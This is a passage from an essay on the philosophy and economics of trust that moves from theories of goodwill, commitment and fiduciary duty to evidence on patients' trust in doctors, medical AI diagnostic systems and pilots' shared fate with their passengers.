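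Many philosophers conclude that self-interest alone supports reliance but not trust. Baier points out that comedians, advertisers and blackmailers all depend on how other people will react, but that doesn't mean they trust those people. A blackmailer whose victim goes to the police has miscalculated, but it would be absurd for him to feel betrayed. Trust seems to need something besides a dependable motive, and much of the argument about what it needs focuses on three difficult cases. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's kindness to get her money, but he does not trust her. A visitor to a foreign city trusts a passer-by's directions while knowing nothing about the passer-by's character. And people sometimes object to being trusted, as a woman might if her partner began to count on her to cook his dinner every night.

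### Goodwill

For Baier, the missing element is the other person's goodwill. The trickster is a problem for this view because he depends on his victim's goodwill as much as her friends do. The cook is also a problem, because few people mind being thought kind, so she cannot be objecting to a belief in her goodwill. Baier accepts that trust can be unwanted, and suggests that proper trust gives the other person some opportunity to accept or refuse it. This condition is sensible, but it does not follow from the idea of goodwill.

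If goodwill means friendly feeling, the visitor has no particular reason to expect it from the passer-by. If it also covers conscientiousness and ordinary decency, the passer-by easily qualifies. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Karen Jones came to worry that such a broad definition makes goodwill "a meaningless catchall" for any positive motive.

Jones had proposed a more demanding version in 1996. She described trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, together with the expectation that she will be moved by the thought that we are counting on her. This explains the cook's objection, because she may be glad that her partner thinks well of her and still not want his dinner to depend on her. It also fits the visitor, who shows the passer-by that he needs help and expects this to matter. It fits less well with a passenger who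 falls asleep on a night train. Baier describes her as trusting the strangers around her, but they may never have considered that she is counting on them.

Cogley, in *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, argues that a skilful trickster can satisfy Jones's conditions for trust. He imagines the fraudster Bernie Madoff telling a victim that a wonderful deal will collapse without her money. Madoff expects her to be moved by the thought that he is counting on her, yet he would have no grounds to feel betrayed if she refused. Cogley therefore adds that the truster must believe that the other person *owes* him goodwill, as friends and spouses owe it to each other. Madoff does not meet this condition, because he knows that his victim owes him no such goodwill.

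Cogley also thinks trust requires belief, whereas Jones required only optimism. A woman whose husband has confessed to an affair might stop checking on him because she believes he will now be faithful. Or she might stop because the checking exhausts her and she wants to stay calm for the children. In the second case, Cogley says, she has entrusted the marriage to her husband without trusting him. This distinction is useful for judging whether trust has good evidence behind it, but it is hard to reconcile with therapeutic trust, in which parents hand over the car keys while half expecting the worst.

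### Readiness to feel betrayed

Richard Holton argues that to trust someone is to rely on them from the "participant stance", the attitude people take towards those they hold responsible for their actions. This stance includes being ready to feel betrayed, but it does not require relying on a special motive. If his victim let him down, the trickster would look for another rather than feel betrayed, so he does not trust the victim. The visitor can trust the passer-by without any theory about their motives, as long as he would take a deliberate lie personally.

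It is harder to tell whether the cook's partner trusts her. He might treat her as a responsible adult and count on dinner without trusting her to provide it, because he knows she never agreed to. Or he might be ready to feel betrayed, but that would not show that he had any right to. Critics of Holton say he does not explain when a sense of betrayal is justified. For instance, someone may fail by accident to do what we trusted them to do. His account also offers little help to a person deciding whether to trust, because being ready to feel betrayed is not evidence of how anyone else will behave.

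### Commitments and obligations

In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, the philosopher Katherine Hawley gives the example of a headteacher who lets noisy children into the school yard every day at noon. Hawley relies on the noise to remind her to take a lunch break. If the children stay indoors one day, the headteacher has not betrayed her, because the headteacher never undertook to remind her of anything. In Hawley's view, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. The commitment can be implicit or come with a job, and the person who has it may not welcome it.

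This account handles the awkward cases well. The cook can answer that she never said she would make dinner. The passer-by who gives directions takes responsibility for their truth, as people generally do when they assert something, and that commitment is enough for the visitor to trust her. The trickster's victim has no commitment to hand over her savings. The trickster might persuade her to promise them, but Hawley could reply that a promise obtained by fraud does not bind her, and that he knows this.

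On Hawley's account, it doesn't matter why the people we trust keep their commitments. In *Trusting groups*, Bennett (2023) objects with the example of a friend who promises to join him at the pub and forgets, but turns up anyway because she made the same promise to someone else in the group. She does what she promised him only by luck, and her arrival is no evidence that he can trust her. Bennett therefore thinks that to trust someone is to be confident that a commitment will *motivate* them. He also includes commitments that nobody could demand, such as an opponent's love of fair play.

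Andrew Kirton gives a different counterexample. After their ship sank, a sailor and other enlisted men were struggling in the water while their officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore their military duty to save officers first. They saved the officers first, and he felt betrayed. Hawley might say that the rescuers had a deeper commitment to save whoever was in most danger. But if she can always find another commitment to fit the feeling of betrayal, her account explains less than it appears to.

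Philip Nickel holds that trusting someone partly means taking them to have an obligation. The trickster does not think his victim is obliged to pay him, whereas the visitor thinks people ought not to lie about the way to the station. The cook resents having a duty pressed on her. Critics object that views like this tie trust too closely to morality. A burglar seems able to trust his accomplice to keep watch, even if neither thinks morality requires it.

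Hertzberg, in *On Being Trusted*, considers how trust obliges the person who receives it. He recalls a scene in Luis Buñuel's film *Los olvidados* in which the principal of a juvenile institution sends Pedro, a boy from a street gang, on an errand with a 50-peso note. Pedro takes the errand seriously because he sees that the principal has every reason to doubt him. A member of his old gang then robs him outside the gates, and he is too ashamed to go back. Hertzberg concludes that someone's trust obliges you more when they have weaker outside reasons for trusting you. If the principal had merely calculated that Pedro was likely to return, Pedro might have felt free to outwit him.

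Hertzberg thinks Baier is wrong to treat trust as something that needs to be supported with evidence. In his view, decent behaviour between people is normal and only bad behaviour needs explaining. People would ask why a stranger lied to a visitor about directions, but not why she gave correct ones. This is a good reason not to demand references from passers-by, but a poor reason to hand over anything valuable. When the principal entrusted Pedro with 50 pesos, Pedro took the trust to heart, but the money still disappeared because he could not protect it.

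A person's commitments and obligations entitle others to expect certain actions of him, but this is different from expecting that he will perform them. A man who has promised to repay a loan is committed to repaying it whether or not he is honest. A lender therefore needs some further reason to think that he will keep his word, such as his character, his interests or the threat of a lawsuit.

### Fiduciary duty and contract

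A *fiduciary duty* is an especially demanding obligation, enforced by law, to put a client's interests before one's own in the matter the client has handed over. Lawyers owe this duty to their clients, company directors to their companies, and trustees to the people whose property they manage. The duty comes with the role, so the truster doesn't have to negotiate for it.

Baier describes contracts as a device that lets suspicious strangers cooperate with very little risk, by stating exactly what each will do and the penalty for failing to do it. But people can only write terms for the problems they foresee, so a contract protects them least where they must leave the most to someone else's discretion. Baier remarks that a householder would never think to make a plumber promise not to blow up her house, and could not list the permissible ways of clearing her drains unless she were a competent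 plumber herself.

Fiduciary duty applies to that discretion. Suppose an elderly man hires an agent to sell his house. The contract may set her fee and require her to find a buyer, but not mention her cousin, who would like to buy the house cheaply. She still has a fiduciary duty not to favour the cousin or take a secret commission from him, even if nobody anticipated this. She may act despite a conflict of interest only if her client understands it and consents.

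The remedies also differ. Someone who breaks a contract normally has to compensate the other side for its loss, whereas a disloyal fiduciary may have to give up her profit even if the client lost nothing. In the English case *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market on behalf of a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it in his own name. The Lord Chancellor made him hand over the lease and its profits, even though the child could not have obtained the lease. A more lenient rule would have given later trustees a reason not to try hard to renew leases for their beneficiaries.

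Taking away the profit can deter even the impatient trustee in the repeated game, who stood to gain an extra 20 by cheating and had only 10 of future business to lose. Suppose abuse is discovered with probability *q*, and a court then takes back the 20. The trustee's expected gain from cheating is 20(1 − *q*) and his expected loss of future business is 10*q*, so cheating stops being profitable once *q* reaches two-thirds. If his clients had nowhere else to go, he would have no business to lose, and cheating would be profitable whenever he had any chance of escaping discovery. This is one reason the law also makes trustees keep accounts and disclose conflicts of interest.

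Philosophers would disagree about whether a client can trust a fiduciary who is loyal only because she fears the courts. Baier would say that the client is relying on a threat rather than trusting her. For Hawley, he can trust her as long as she has a commitment and meets it. The law gives the client some protection either way. It cannot create goodwill, but it removes much of the profit in disloyalty, so the fiduciary is less likely to have to choose between the client's interests and her own.

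### Can a company be trustworthy?

Most AI developers are companies, and a company may not be capable of goodwill. Its employees may care about customers, but they can leave or be overruled. Baier counted firms among possible trustees in 1986, but Hawley notes that Baier later said her account could not easily cover trust in organisations.

Hawley doubts that we need to think of organisations as trustworthy rather than just reliable. She thinks the distinction matters for individuals because they have no general duty to be reliable in every way that would suit us. Calling someone untrustworthy means saying that they failed to be reliable where they did have a duty to be. But we can demand that public institutions, at least, be reliable wherever it matters to us.

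Hawley also argues that we can resent people instead of organisations. A householder resents whoever sprayed graffiti on her front door, even if she never finds out who did it, but she does not resent the wind for blowing litter into her garden. Someone misled by an official report can likewise resent the people who produced it. Hawley compares such a report to a reading from a complicated machine, whose designers and operators are answerable for its accuracy. Even if all the staff of a propaganda agency do their jobs well, the public can blame the people who set it up. She does not think these arguments are conclusive, and allows that groups might turn out to be trustworthy in the way people are.

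Bennett replies that we already distinguish trusting an organisation from relying on it. A corrupt politician may rely on his country's courts to be too feeble to convict him, but he does not trust them. Someone who dislikes the profit motive might still rely on it to make drug companies develop a vaccine quickly. Bennett thinks we can trust an organisation, rather than merely rely on it, if it can make commitments, act on them, and respond to reasons that others give it. A company that opens a factory commits itself to obeying the pollution laws. It can work out what the laws require and change its methods if its neighbours show that it is breaking them.

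Trust in a company is also not always just trust in its staff. Bennett points out that people can remain confident in an institution after its personnel change, and can doubt a dysfunctional one even if they think well of everyone who works there. Pouryousefi and Tallant (2022), in *Empirical and philosophical reflections on trust*, use data on attitudes to British banks to argue that people are often angry with the banks themselves and not just the bankers. Hawley could accept this evidence of how people feel, since she thinks such feelings are common and may be misplaced. Bennett himself thinks resentment of a company may be a mistake, because a company cannot feel the pain of those it has wronged.

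Bennett argues persuasively that companies can have commitments, and commitments can outlast the managers who made them. But a trustee with goodwill would also help in situations nobody had foreseen, which a company's commitments may not cover. To decide whether to trust a company, people therefore need to find out what it has committed to, who could change those commitments, and what would happen if they did.

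### Baier's moral test

Trust can be reasonable and still be bad. Baier argues that in an unjust relationship it may even be praiseworthy to betray it. She proposes a test of whether trust is morally decent, which has four steps:

1. Find out what each party counts on in the other to keep the relationship going. It might be love, pride in good work, fear or ignorance.
2. Imagine that the other party learns this.
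3. Ask whether the knowledge would weaken the quality in question.
4. To the extent that it would, the trust is morally bad.

Baier's main example is an old-fashioned marriage in which the husband leaves the care of the children to his wife. Suppose he counts on her to raise them as he wishes partly because he controls the money and could take the children away. He may be sensible to go on trusting her if she has some goodwill towards him and the penalties would outweigh her temptation to defy him. But the marriage fails the test, because if she realised that he was counting on her fear, a woman of normal pride would look for ways to become less afraid, perhaps by quietly saving her own money. It also fails if the wife does as she likes and counts on him to be too gullible to notice, since he would become less gullible once he knew.

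If each parent counts on the other's love for the children, both can know this without harm, and knowing it may even strengthen their love. Professional pride also usually survives when people reveal that they rely on it. Baier insists that her test doesn't turn relationships into contracts, because a contract states what each side will do, while the test concerns what each side relies on in the other's psychology.

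The test can also apply to a firm. A gym might offer a cheap first year, with a clause deep in its terms that triples the price afterwards and requires six months' notice to cancel. Most of its profit comes from members who never read the clause. If the gym put up a sign saying that it counted on members not to read the terms, many would read them and leave. The gym fails the test because it depends on members not knowing something that the sign would prompt them to find out. A rival gym might have terms that are just as long and just as widely unread, but that contain nothing members would mind. It could put up an honest sign about its terms and lose hardly anyone, so it passes the test because it doesn't depend on members leaving the terms unread.

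A shopkeeper who learned that his customers were relying on his desire for profit would still want the profit. Self-interest can therefore pass Baier's test, even though she thinks it supports only reliance, not trust. The test identifies relationships that depend on fear or deception, but a relationship can involve neither and still lack goodwill.

Members of the first gym might also not care about the sign. They may already suspect that companies count on them not to read the terms, and still not have time to read them. Baier lists inattention among the qualities that may or may not survive exposure. Her test assumes that most people have enough pride to resent being used, and she admits that if they do not, "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust" may pass it. But some acceptable arrangements depend on fear or ignorance. We rely partly on fear to keep our fellow citizens from open crime,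 and we accept that intelligence officers must keep secrets from us.

Baier has other doubts about her test. It examines one relationship between two parties at a time, but people's dealings depend on a network of trust and distrust. If the gym persuaded its members to hand over their friends' telephone numbers, it could be open with the members and still wrong the friends. Young children cannot apply the test to their parents, and it is little help in judging brief encounters, such as those between strangers in a library, or trust between generations that never meet.

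Baier's last worry is that a couple could damage their marriage by using the test, even if the marriage would have passed. She suggests that it may be wiser to use the test only where some distrust already exists, but she admits that waiting for distrust is a very risky bet that the arrangements people live under are just.

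## Why patients have reason to trust doctors, and when they do not

An obstetrician tells a woman in labour that her baby may be in distress and recommends a caesarean. She cannot interpret the monitor, and there is no time to ask another doctor. If she agrees and the baby is healthy, she will probably never know whether she needed the operation.

Medical advice is often a credence good, like a mechanic's repair, but a patient is more vulnerable than a car owner. She may be frightened or in pain, and a mistake may be permanent. In *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020), the philosopher Joshua Hatherley observes that sickness forces patients to trust somebody. In his view, the patient's vulnerability and the power it gives the doctor oblige the doctor to use that power for the patient's benefit.

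Patients also learn less from experience than most buyers do. Someone who buys bread every day soon learns which baker is good, but few people have the same serious illness often enough to compare treatments. Even the result of a treatment is weak evidence of how good the doctor is, because some patients recover despite bad treatment and others die despite good treatment.

### What a patient buys

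In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why people expect doctors to behave differently from shopkeepers. Patients are largely buying information, in the form of skilled care. They would need to have that information already to know what it was worth, so they cannot shop for treatment as they shop for shoes.

Arrow imagines an ideal insurance policy that pays out whenever treatment fails to help. A patient with this policy would not mind how much more the doctor knew, because in effect she would pay only for results. Such insurance is hard to sell, partly because an insurer cannot easily tell whether a bad result was avoidable. The patient therefore wants some other assurance that the doctor is using his knowledge for her benefit, and Arrow thinks professional norms arose to provide it. The doctor's obligation to follow best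 practice is "part of the commodity the physician sells", even though the patient cannot inspect it thoroughly.

When Arrow wrote, American doctors hardly advertised or competed openly on price. People expected doctors to give advice about further treatment without regard to their own income, and to treat patients who could not pay. For-profit hospitals had only about 3% of hospital beds in 1958. Arrow suggested that doctors who want patients' trust avoid openly seeking profit, because patients see it as a sign that they cannot trust a doctor.

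This explains why the norms exist better than it shows that patients should rely on them. A doctor who never haggles may still order unnecessary tests, because he can avoid looking greedy while profiting in ways patients cannot see. Arrow's contemporary Reuben Kessel argued that doctors charged rich patients more than poor ones because that is how a monopoly maximises its profits. Arrow found the evidence for this unconvincing. He also thought that doctors could not have obtained their strict licensing laws without public pressure for some guarantee of quality. Some of the norms have weakened since. In 1979, for example, the Federal Trade Commission ordered the American Medical Association to drop its restrictions on advertising.

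### The grounds for trusting a doctor

A doctor and his patient usually both want her to get better. He may care about her or take pride in good work. But his own life does not depend on the outcome, and if he charges for each procedure, he earns money by treating her whether or not she recovers. Arrow mentions a popular belief that doctors in China were once paid only while their patients were well. That would align the two sides' interests more closely, but it would also give doctors a reason to avoid people likely to fall ill.

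A doctor has duties to a patient regardless of how he feels about her. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023) quotes a definition under which a doctor who takes on a patient agrees to keep her confidences, explain her options, obtain her consent, and give her time to find another doctor before he stops treating her. The law enforces some of these duties, but countries differ on how far a doctor is a fiduciary. Canada's Supreme Court held in 1992 that a doctor's fiduciary duty entitles patients to see their medical records. Australia's High Court refused to recognise such a right in 1996.

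A patient can also check a doctor's training and licence before they meet. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* compares a patient who trusts a good doctor because of the doctor's education, experience and licence with one who trusts the same doctor because he is a distant friend of her sister-in-law. Both receive good treatment, but only the first patient's trust rests on evidence that the doctor deserves it. The second would have trusted a quack with the same connection. However, Arrow, crediting Kessel, notes that licensing guarantees training but not continued good performance as medicine changes. Britain responded to this problem in 2012 by requiring doctors to revalidate their licences, normally every five years.

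Patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a regulator can end his career. But a patient who does not know that her operation was unnecessary will not complain about it. Studies of childbirth have found that the risk of a lawsuit has at most a fairly small effect on treatment. Sanctions probably do more to prevent gross misconduct than to correct advice that slightly favours the more profitable treatment.

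Other doctors can judge what the patient cannot. Arrow notes that a second opinion offers some protection, for a fee. It helps most if the second doctor won't carry out the treatment and so gains nothing by recommending it, but it is no use to the woman in labour. Colleagues also see each other's work informally, and Arrow thought this happened more in surgery and hospital care than in general practice. A surgeon's reputation among anaesthetists and nurses may therefore be better evidence than the praise of grateful patients. But colleagues may depend on him for work or share his bad habits, and they may prefer not to report him.

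### How doctors treat other doctors

If doctors' interests matched those of their patients, patients who were doctors should receive much the same treatment as anybody else. Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, tested this with hospital births in California from 1996 to 2005. They identified the mothers who were doctors from the state's register of licensed doctors. Their main sample was about 582,500 first births to mothers aged 24 to 45, in families where at least one parent had a degree. The mother was a doctor in 3,286 of these births.

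In most hospitals, obstetricians charged for each service and typically earned a few hundred dollars more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth, although the operation takes less time on average. Johnson and Rehavi modelled the temptation this creates. Let π be the extra profit from a caesarean and *p* the obstetrician's estimate of the chance that the patient can judge the advice. A patient who can judge it will refuse an unnecessary operation and think less of the obstetrician for suggesting it. In the simplest version of the model, the obstetrician recommends surgery even to patients whose need for it falls short of the proper medical threshold by as much as

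(1 − *p*)π / 2*p*.

If *p* is 1, this margin is zero and the obstetrician gives the right advice. The margin is half of π if *p* is 0.5, and four and a half times π if *p* is 0.1. The obstetrician in the model needs no goodwill to behave well towards an expert. Patients who know nothing also gain some protection when the obstetrician cannot tell them apart from those who know a lot.

The data fitted the model well. After adjusting for medical risks and social background, Johnson and Rehavi found that mothers who were doctors had a caesarean rate 2.14 percentage points, or 7%, lower than that of other mothers. The entire difference came from unscheduled caesareans. One would expect expertise to matter in these cases, because guidelines are often vague about when to give up on labour, and a mother who is not a doctor has to rely on the obstetrician's judgement.

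The researchers then looked at hospitals owned by a health insurer, which paid nearly all its doctors a salary and saved money when they avoided surgery. The caesarean rate for mothers who were not doctors was almost 5 percentage points lower in these hospitals than elsewhere, while the rate for mothers who were doctors was about the same. The hospitals' finances seem to have affected treatment only for the patients who could not judge it.

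In Texas, mothers who were doctors in specialties relevant to childbirth, such as paediatrics, had caesarean rates about 4 percentage points lower than mothers who were not doctors. For doctors in other specialties, such as dermatology, the difference was only about 1 point. Respect for colleagues is therefore a less likely explanation for the lower rates, because it would have given obstetricians no reason to treat the two groups differently. Doctors might still differ from other patients in ways that the researchers could not measure.

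In the hospitals that charged for each service, mothers who were doctors had fewer serious tears and infections than other mothers, by a little over 1 point each, so they do not seem to have avoided operations they needed. Paying doctors a salary did not solve the problem, because in the insurer's hospitals, mothers who were not doctors had more serious tears and haemorrhages than similar mothers elsewhere, by 3.4 and 1.8 points. Some of them may have preferred that risk to an operation, but a hospital can save money by doing too little, just as it can earn money by doing too much. Two extra caesareans in every hundred births are a good reason for mothers to ask questions in the delivery room, but not to stay away from it.

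### Unnecessary fillings and free lunches

*Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2020) reports a more direct test, in which an undercover patient visited 180 dentists in Switzerland. He had a shallow spot of decay that did not need treatment, but 28% of the dentists recommended treating it. Those with shorter waiting times were more likely to do so, which suggests that some were trying to fill empty appointments. On some visits the patient indicated that he had looked up his condition, but this did not significantly reduce unnecessary recommendations. Reading about an illness may therefore protect a patient much less than being a doctor does.

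Drug companies can influence doctors with very small gifts. *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) examined the records of almost 280,000 American doctors. Most of the payments studied were for meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had accepted a single meal promoting a drug had higher odds of prescribing it than doctors who had accepted none. The odds were 18% higher for a cholesterol drug and more than twice as high for an antidepressant.

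Payments from drug companies change what doctors prescribe, but they do not seem to make doctors loyal to the companies. In *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021) followed the same doctors over time and found that they prescribed more of a drug in the months after a payment from its maker. Their prescribing had not been rising faster than other doctors' before the payment, which is evidence against the explanation that companies were buying lunch for doctors who already liked their products. When a drug's patent expired, doctors who had taken the company's money switched their patients to cheap copies just as quickly as those who had not.

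A doctor who accepts lunch from a drug company may care a great deal about her patients and sincerely believe that the lunch doesn't affect what she prescribes. But her goodwill protects patients only from influences that she notices and wants to resist. For protection from other influences, patients need a rule against these lunches, or at least a public record of them.

### Tuskegee

In 1932 the United States Public Health Service began to study untreated syphilis in Black men in Macon County, Alabama, near the town of Tuskegee. It recruited about 400 men with the disease and 200 without it. The doctors said they were treating the men for "bad blood". They performed painful spinal taps for research, but described them as a special free treatment. By the late 1940s penicillin was the standard cure for syphilis, but the researchers kept it from the men so they could keep observing the disease.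 The study ended only in 1972, after a former employee of the service gave the story to the press.

The men in the Tuskegee syphilis study had most of the usual grounds for trusting their doctors. The doctors were licensed and worked for the government, and a nurse the men knew well visited them for decades. But the doctors did not share the men's aim, since they wanted to follow the disease until the men died and then carry out autopsies. Scrutiny by other doctors did not protect the men either, because it only protects patients whose welfare those doctors care about. The researchers had published their results in medical journals since the 1930s, and a panel that reviewed the study in 1969 allowed it to continue.

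Black Americans had good evidence for distrusting doctors after 1972, when the press revealed that the Tuskegee study had left Black men with syphilis untreated. *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (Alsan and Wanamaker, 2018) compared older Black men with other groups before and after the disclosure, taking into account how far they lived from Macon County, where the study took place. It estimated that the disclosure led Black men to see doctors less often and cut their life expectancy at age 45 by up to a year and a half. These estimates assume that nothing else changed in the same places at the same time. But they illustrate how justified distrust can harm patients, who may avoid even an excellent doctor because they have no safe way to find out that the doctor is good.

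### Trust in doctors since 2020

The share of Americans with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024, according to *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic in a 50-State Survey of US Adults* (Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2024). But people's confidence in their own healthcare providers was still high in August 2026, at the end of a national survey that the Annenberg Public Policy Center had run since April 2021, according to *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* (Rozansky, 2026).

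However, confidence has fallen in the federal health agencies that doctors rely on. The Annenberg survey recorded significant declines in 2025 for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, the National Institutes of Health, which fund research, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *One Year In* (2026), a poll of 2,205 adults by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that 50% of the public trusted the CDC's health recommendations, down from 77% a year earlier.

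These results are compatible, because a person can think well of her own doctor and badly of the profession. She has met her own doctor, but patients can judge a doctor's manner more easily than his competence, so her confidence is only moderate evidence that he deserves it. His advice also depends partly on the agencies she distrusts. When he recommends a vaccine, he relies on the FDA's judgement that it is safe, and he has almost certainly not checked the data himself.

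### Doctors who use AI

A doctor who consults an AI system relies on its developer in a similar way. The system may well be more competent than the doctor. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while general physicians who could use reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

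Park (2026) reports in a Korean news article that the study used 304 hard cases and that physicians without reference materials got only 22% of them right. Park also notes that hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams, whom the study did not test. The study was a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that it did not establish what happens to patients. Microsoft has arranged further research with real patients at a hospital in Boston. But for a patient whose alternative is a general physician working alone, the AI's lack of competence is no longer the obvious reason to hesitate to trust it.

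In a 2020 paper, Hatherley imagines a patient, Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness and has seen the same family doctor, Dr Smith, for 15 years. If an AI system became better than Dr Smith at diagnosing illness and choosing treatments, she would be obliged to defer to it, as she would to any more accurate source, and Brendan would in effect be relying on the system. Hatherley argues that Brendan could not trust it, because it has no goodwill towards him and no interest in keeping up their relationship, and nobody could sensibly blame it for a fatal mistake. He concludes that as patients came to rely on such systems, they might lose some of the trust that makes the relationship between doctor and patient valuable.

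One reply is that Dr Smith is still involved in Brendan's care. Doctors already rely on laboratory tests they could not perform themselves, and their patients still have reason to trust them. Hatherley agrees that an AI system used like a stethoscope would do little harm, because the patient would still be trusting the doctor's judgement. He is concerned about systems that replace this judgement. Even then, Dr Smith could defer to the system because she wants the best for Brendan, and she might notice that he is too depressed to follow the treatment it recommends. The danger seems greatest when she is not free to disagree with the system, for instance because her hospital disciplines doctors who overrule it.

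The cardiologist Eric Topol hopes AI will relieve doctors of enough work to give them time to restore "the human touch". In his 2023 thesis, Hatherley argues that AI is more likely to harm the relationship between doctors and patients than to improve it. Much depends on who controls the time saved. A hospital paid for each appointment has a reason to fill that time with more appointments.

If Dr Smith tells Brendan that the system is reliable, she is vouching for something neither of them can verify. She cannot see how it reaches its conclusions, and she may know little about the companies behind it. According to a Ukrainian news report (Syzov, 2026), MAI-DxO achieved its best results with models built by OpenAI, so a doctor who recommended it would be vouching for the work of at least two companies. Coleman's banker could vouch for the shipowner because he knew the man and had the bank's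 money at stake. Dr Smith risks her reputation and possibly a lawsuit, but she does not know the developers as the banker knew the shipowner.

However, doctors already vouch for many things they have not verified. A psychiatrist can responsibly prescribe lithium without knowing exactly how it works, because trials have shown that it is effective. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar defence of opaque AI systems by Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma. They think doctors can justifiably trust such a system if researchers have validated it and tested its robustness, it has a good record in use, and experts' knowledge supports it. A patient who cannot assess any of this could look for approval by a regulator such as the FDA.

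This is a good answer when the test conditions resemble those in the clinic. It is weaker for a patient from an ethnic minority if the developer trained the system only on data from other groups, and she would be right to distrust its diagnosis. A developer can also change a system after the tests, whereas a pill's ingredients stay the same. FDA approval reassures only people who trust the FDA, and that trust is now harder to take for granted.

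Patients tend to think less of doctors who use AI. In *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013) asked people to rate doctors in short written scenarios. Participants rated a doctor who used a computerised aid less favourably than one who made the diagnosis unaided. They did not mark down a doctor who consulted an expert colleague, so they were not simply objecting to a doctor who needed help.

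The effect has persisted with more recent systems. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 2,280 people identical answers to medical questions. Participants found the answers less reliable and empathetic if they believed AI had been involved, even alongside a doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the same researchers showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for fictional family doctors. Those who read that the doctor used AI rated the doctor less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, even if the AI only helped with administration.

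These were first impressions of strangers, and Brendan might react differently if Dr Smith explained why she used the system. Some of the distrust may also be misplaced, given how well the best systems now perform. But the distrust gives doctors a reason to keep quiet about using AI, and a doctor who kept quiet would be relying on her patients not knowing. By Baier's test, that would be a bad basis for trust even if the diagnoses were excellent.

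The argument about AI developers therefore needs to qualify its third premise, that patients usually have grounds to trust their doctors. The woman in labour has reason to accept her obstetrician's advice even if she knows nothing about him or her, because a medical school, a licensing board and the other staff in the room have had some chance to judge the obstetrician's character. She would have less reason if she knew that the hospital profited from each operation. The men in Macon County had less reason to trust their doctors than they could have known. Doctors of good character make up for some of the faults of institutions, and institutions restrain some doctors of bad character, but patients are in real danger when both fail.

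## Why passengers have reason to trust pilots

Unlike a surgeon, who is physically safe even if the operation kills his patient, a pilot who crashes an airliner usually dies with his passengers. People in aviation call this *shared fate*, and it gives a passenger a reason to trust a pilot she has never met. She doesn't need to know whether he is honest or cares about her, as long as he wants to live and can't save himself without saving her.

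Suppose a pilot could gain $50 by taking a shortcut, such as skipping a check for ice on the wings, that raises the risk of a fatal crash by 1 in 100,000. If he values his life at $10 million, his expected loss is $10 million / 100,000, or $100. That is more than he would gain, so he refuses. Now suppose a designer on the ground could gain $50 by leaving out a test, which adds the same risk. A crash would not kill him, but it might ruin his career, a loss he puts at $500,000. His expected loss is at most $5, so he leaves out the test. The designer may be no more selfish than the pilot, but he chooses differently because he would lose less in a crash.

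Shared fate gives passengers limited protection because it makes the pilot count only his own life. On the same figures, if he has 150 passengers who value their lives as he does, the shortcut costs them $15,000 in total, yet a purely selfish pilot would take it for $200.

A risk of 1 in 100,000 is also very high for modern aviation. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, so the shortcut would make a flight more than 50 times as dangerous as the average one. A lapse that doubled the average risk would cost the pilot less than $2 in expected loss, and he might accept that to get home twenty minutes earlier. So although shared fate gives pilots a strong reason to avoid gross recklessness, it gives them only a weak reason to avoid the small lapses that matter most when flying is already so safe.

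The pilot's interests merely coincide with the passengers'. He wants to live too, so he would fly just as carefully if he disliked everyone on board. The arrangement still passes Baier's test, because learning that his passengers were counting on his wish to live would not make him want to live any less.

### Germanwings 9525

The argument fails if the pilot wants to die. On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. According to BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report of France's air accident investigators, the co-pilot waited about half a minute and then set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. People outside called him on the interphone, knocked, and then struck the door violently. They couldn't get in because he kept the door locked and it was built to resist hijackers. About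 ten minutes after the descent began, the plane hit a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

The co-pilot had severe depression in 2008 and 2009, and his medical certificate would have become invalid if he relapsed. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor diagnosed possible psychosis and recommended psychiatric treatment in hospital. Neither the doctors nor the co-pilot told the aviation authorities, and he did not give his employer all his sick notes. The BEA thought he probably feared losing his right to fly, and noted that he had no insurance against the loss of income. German rules also left doctors unsure when they could break a patient's confidence. A pilot's stake in his career is normally a reason to be careful, but it gave this co-pilot a reason to hide his illness.

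A second pilot is some protection, because he probably wants to live even if the first does not. In 2012 a JetBlue captain began to preach incoherently on a flight to Las Vegas and then left the cockpit. His co-pilot brought in an off-duty captain to help, asked the passengers to restrain him, and landed safely. But in 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately flew his plane into the ground, and his co-pilot could not stop him. Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times.

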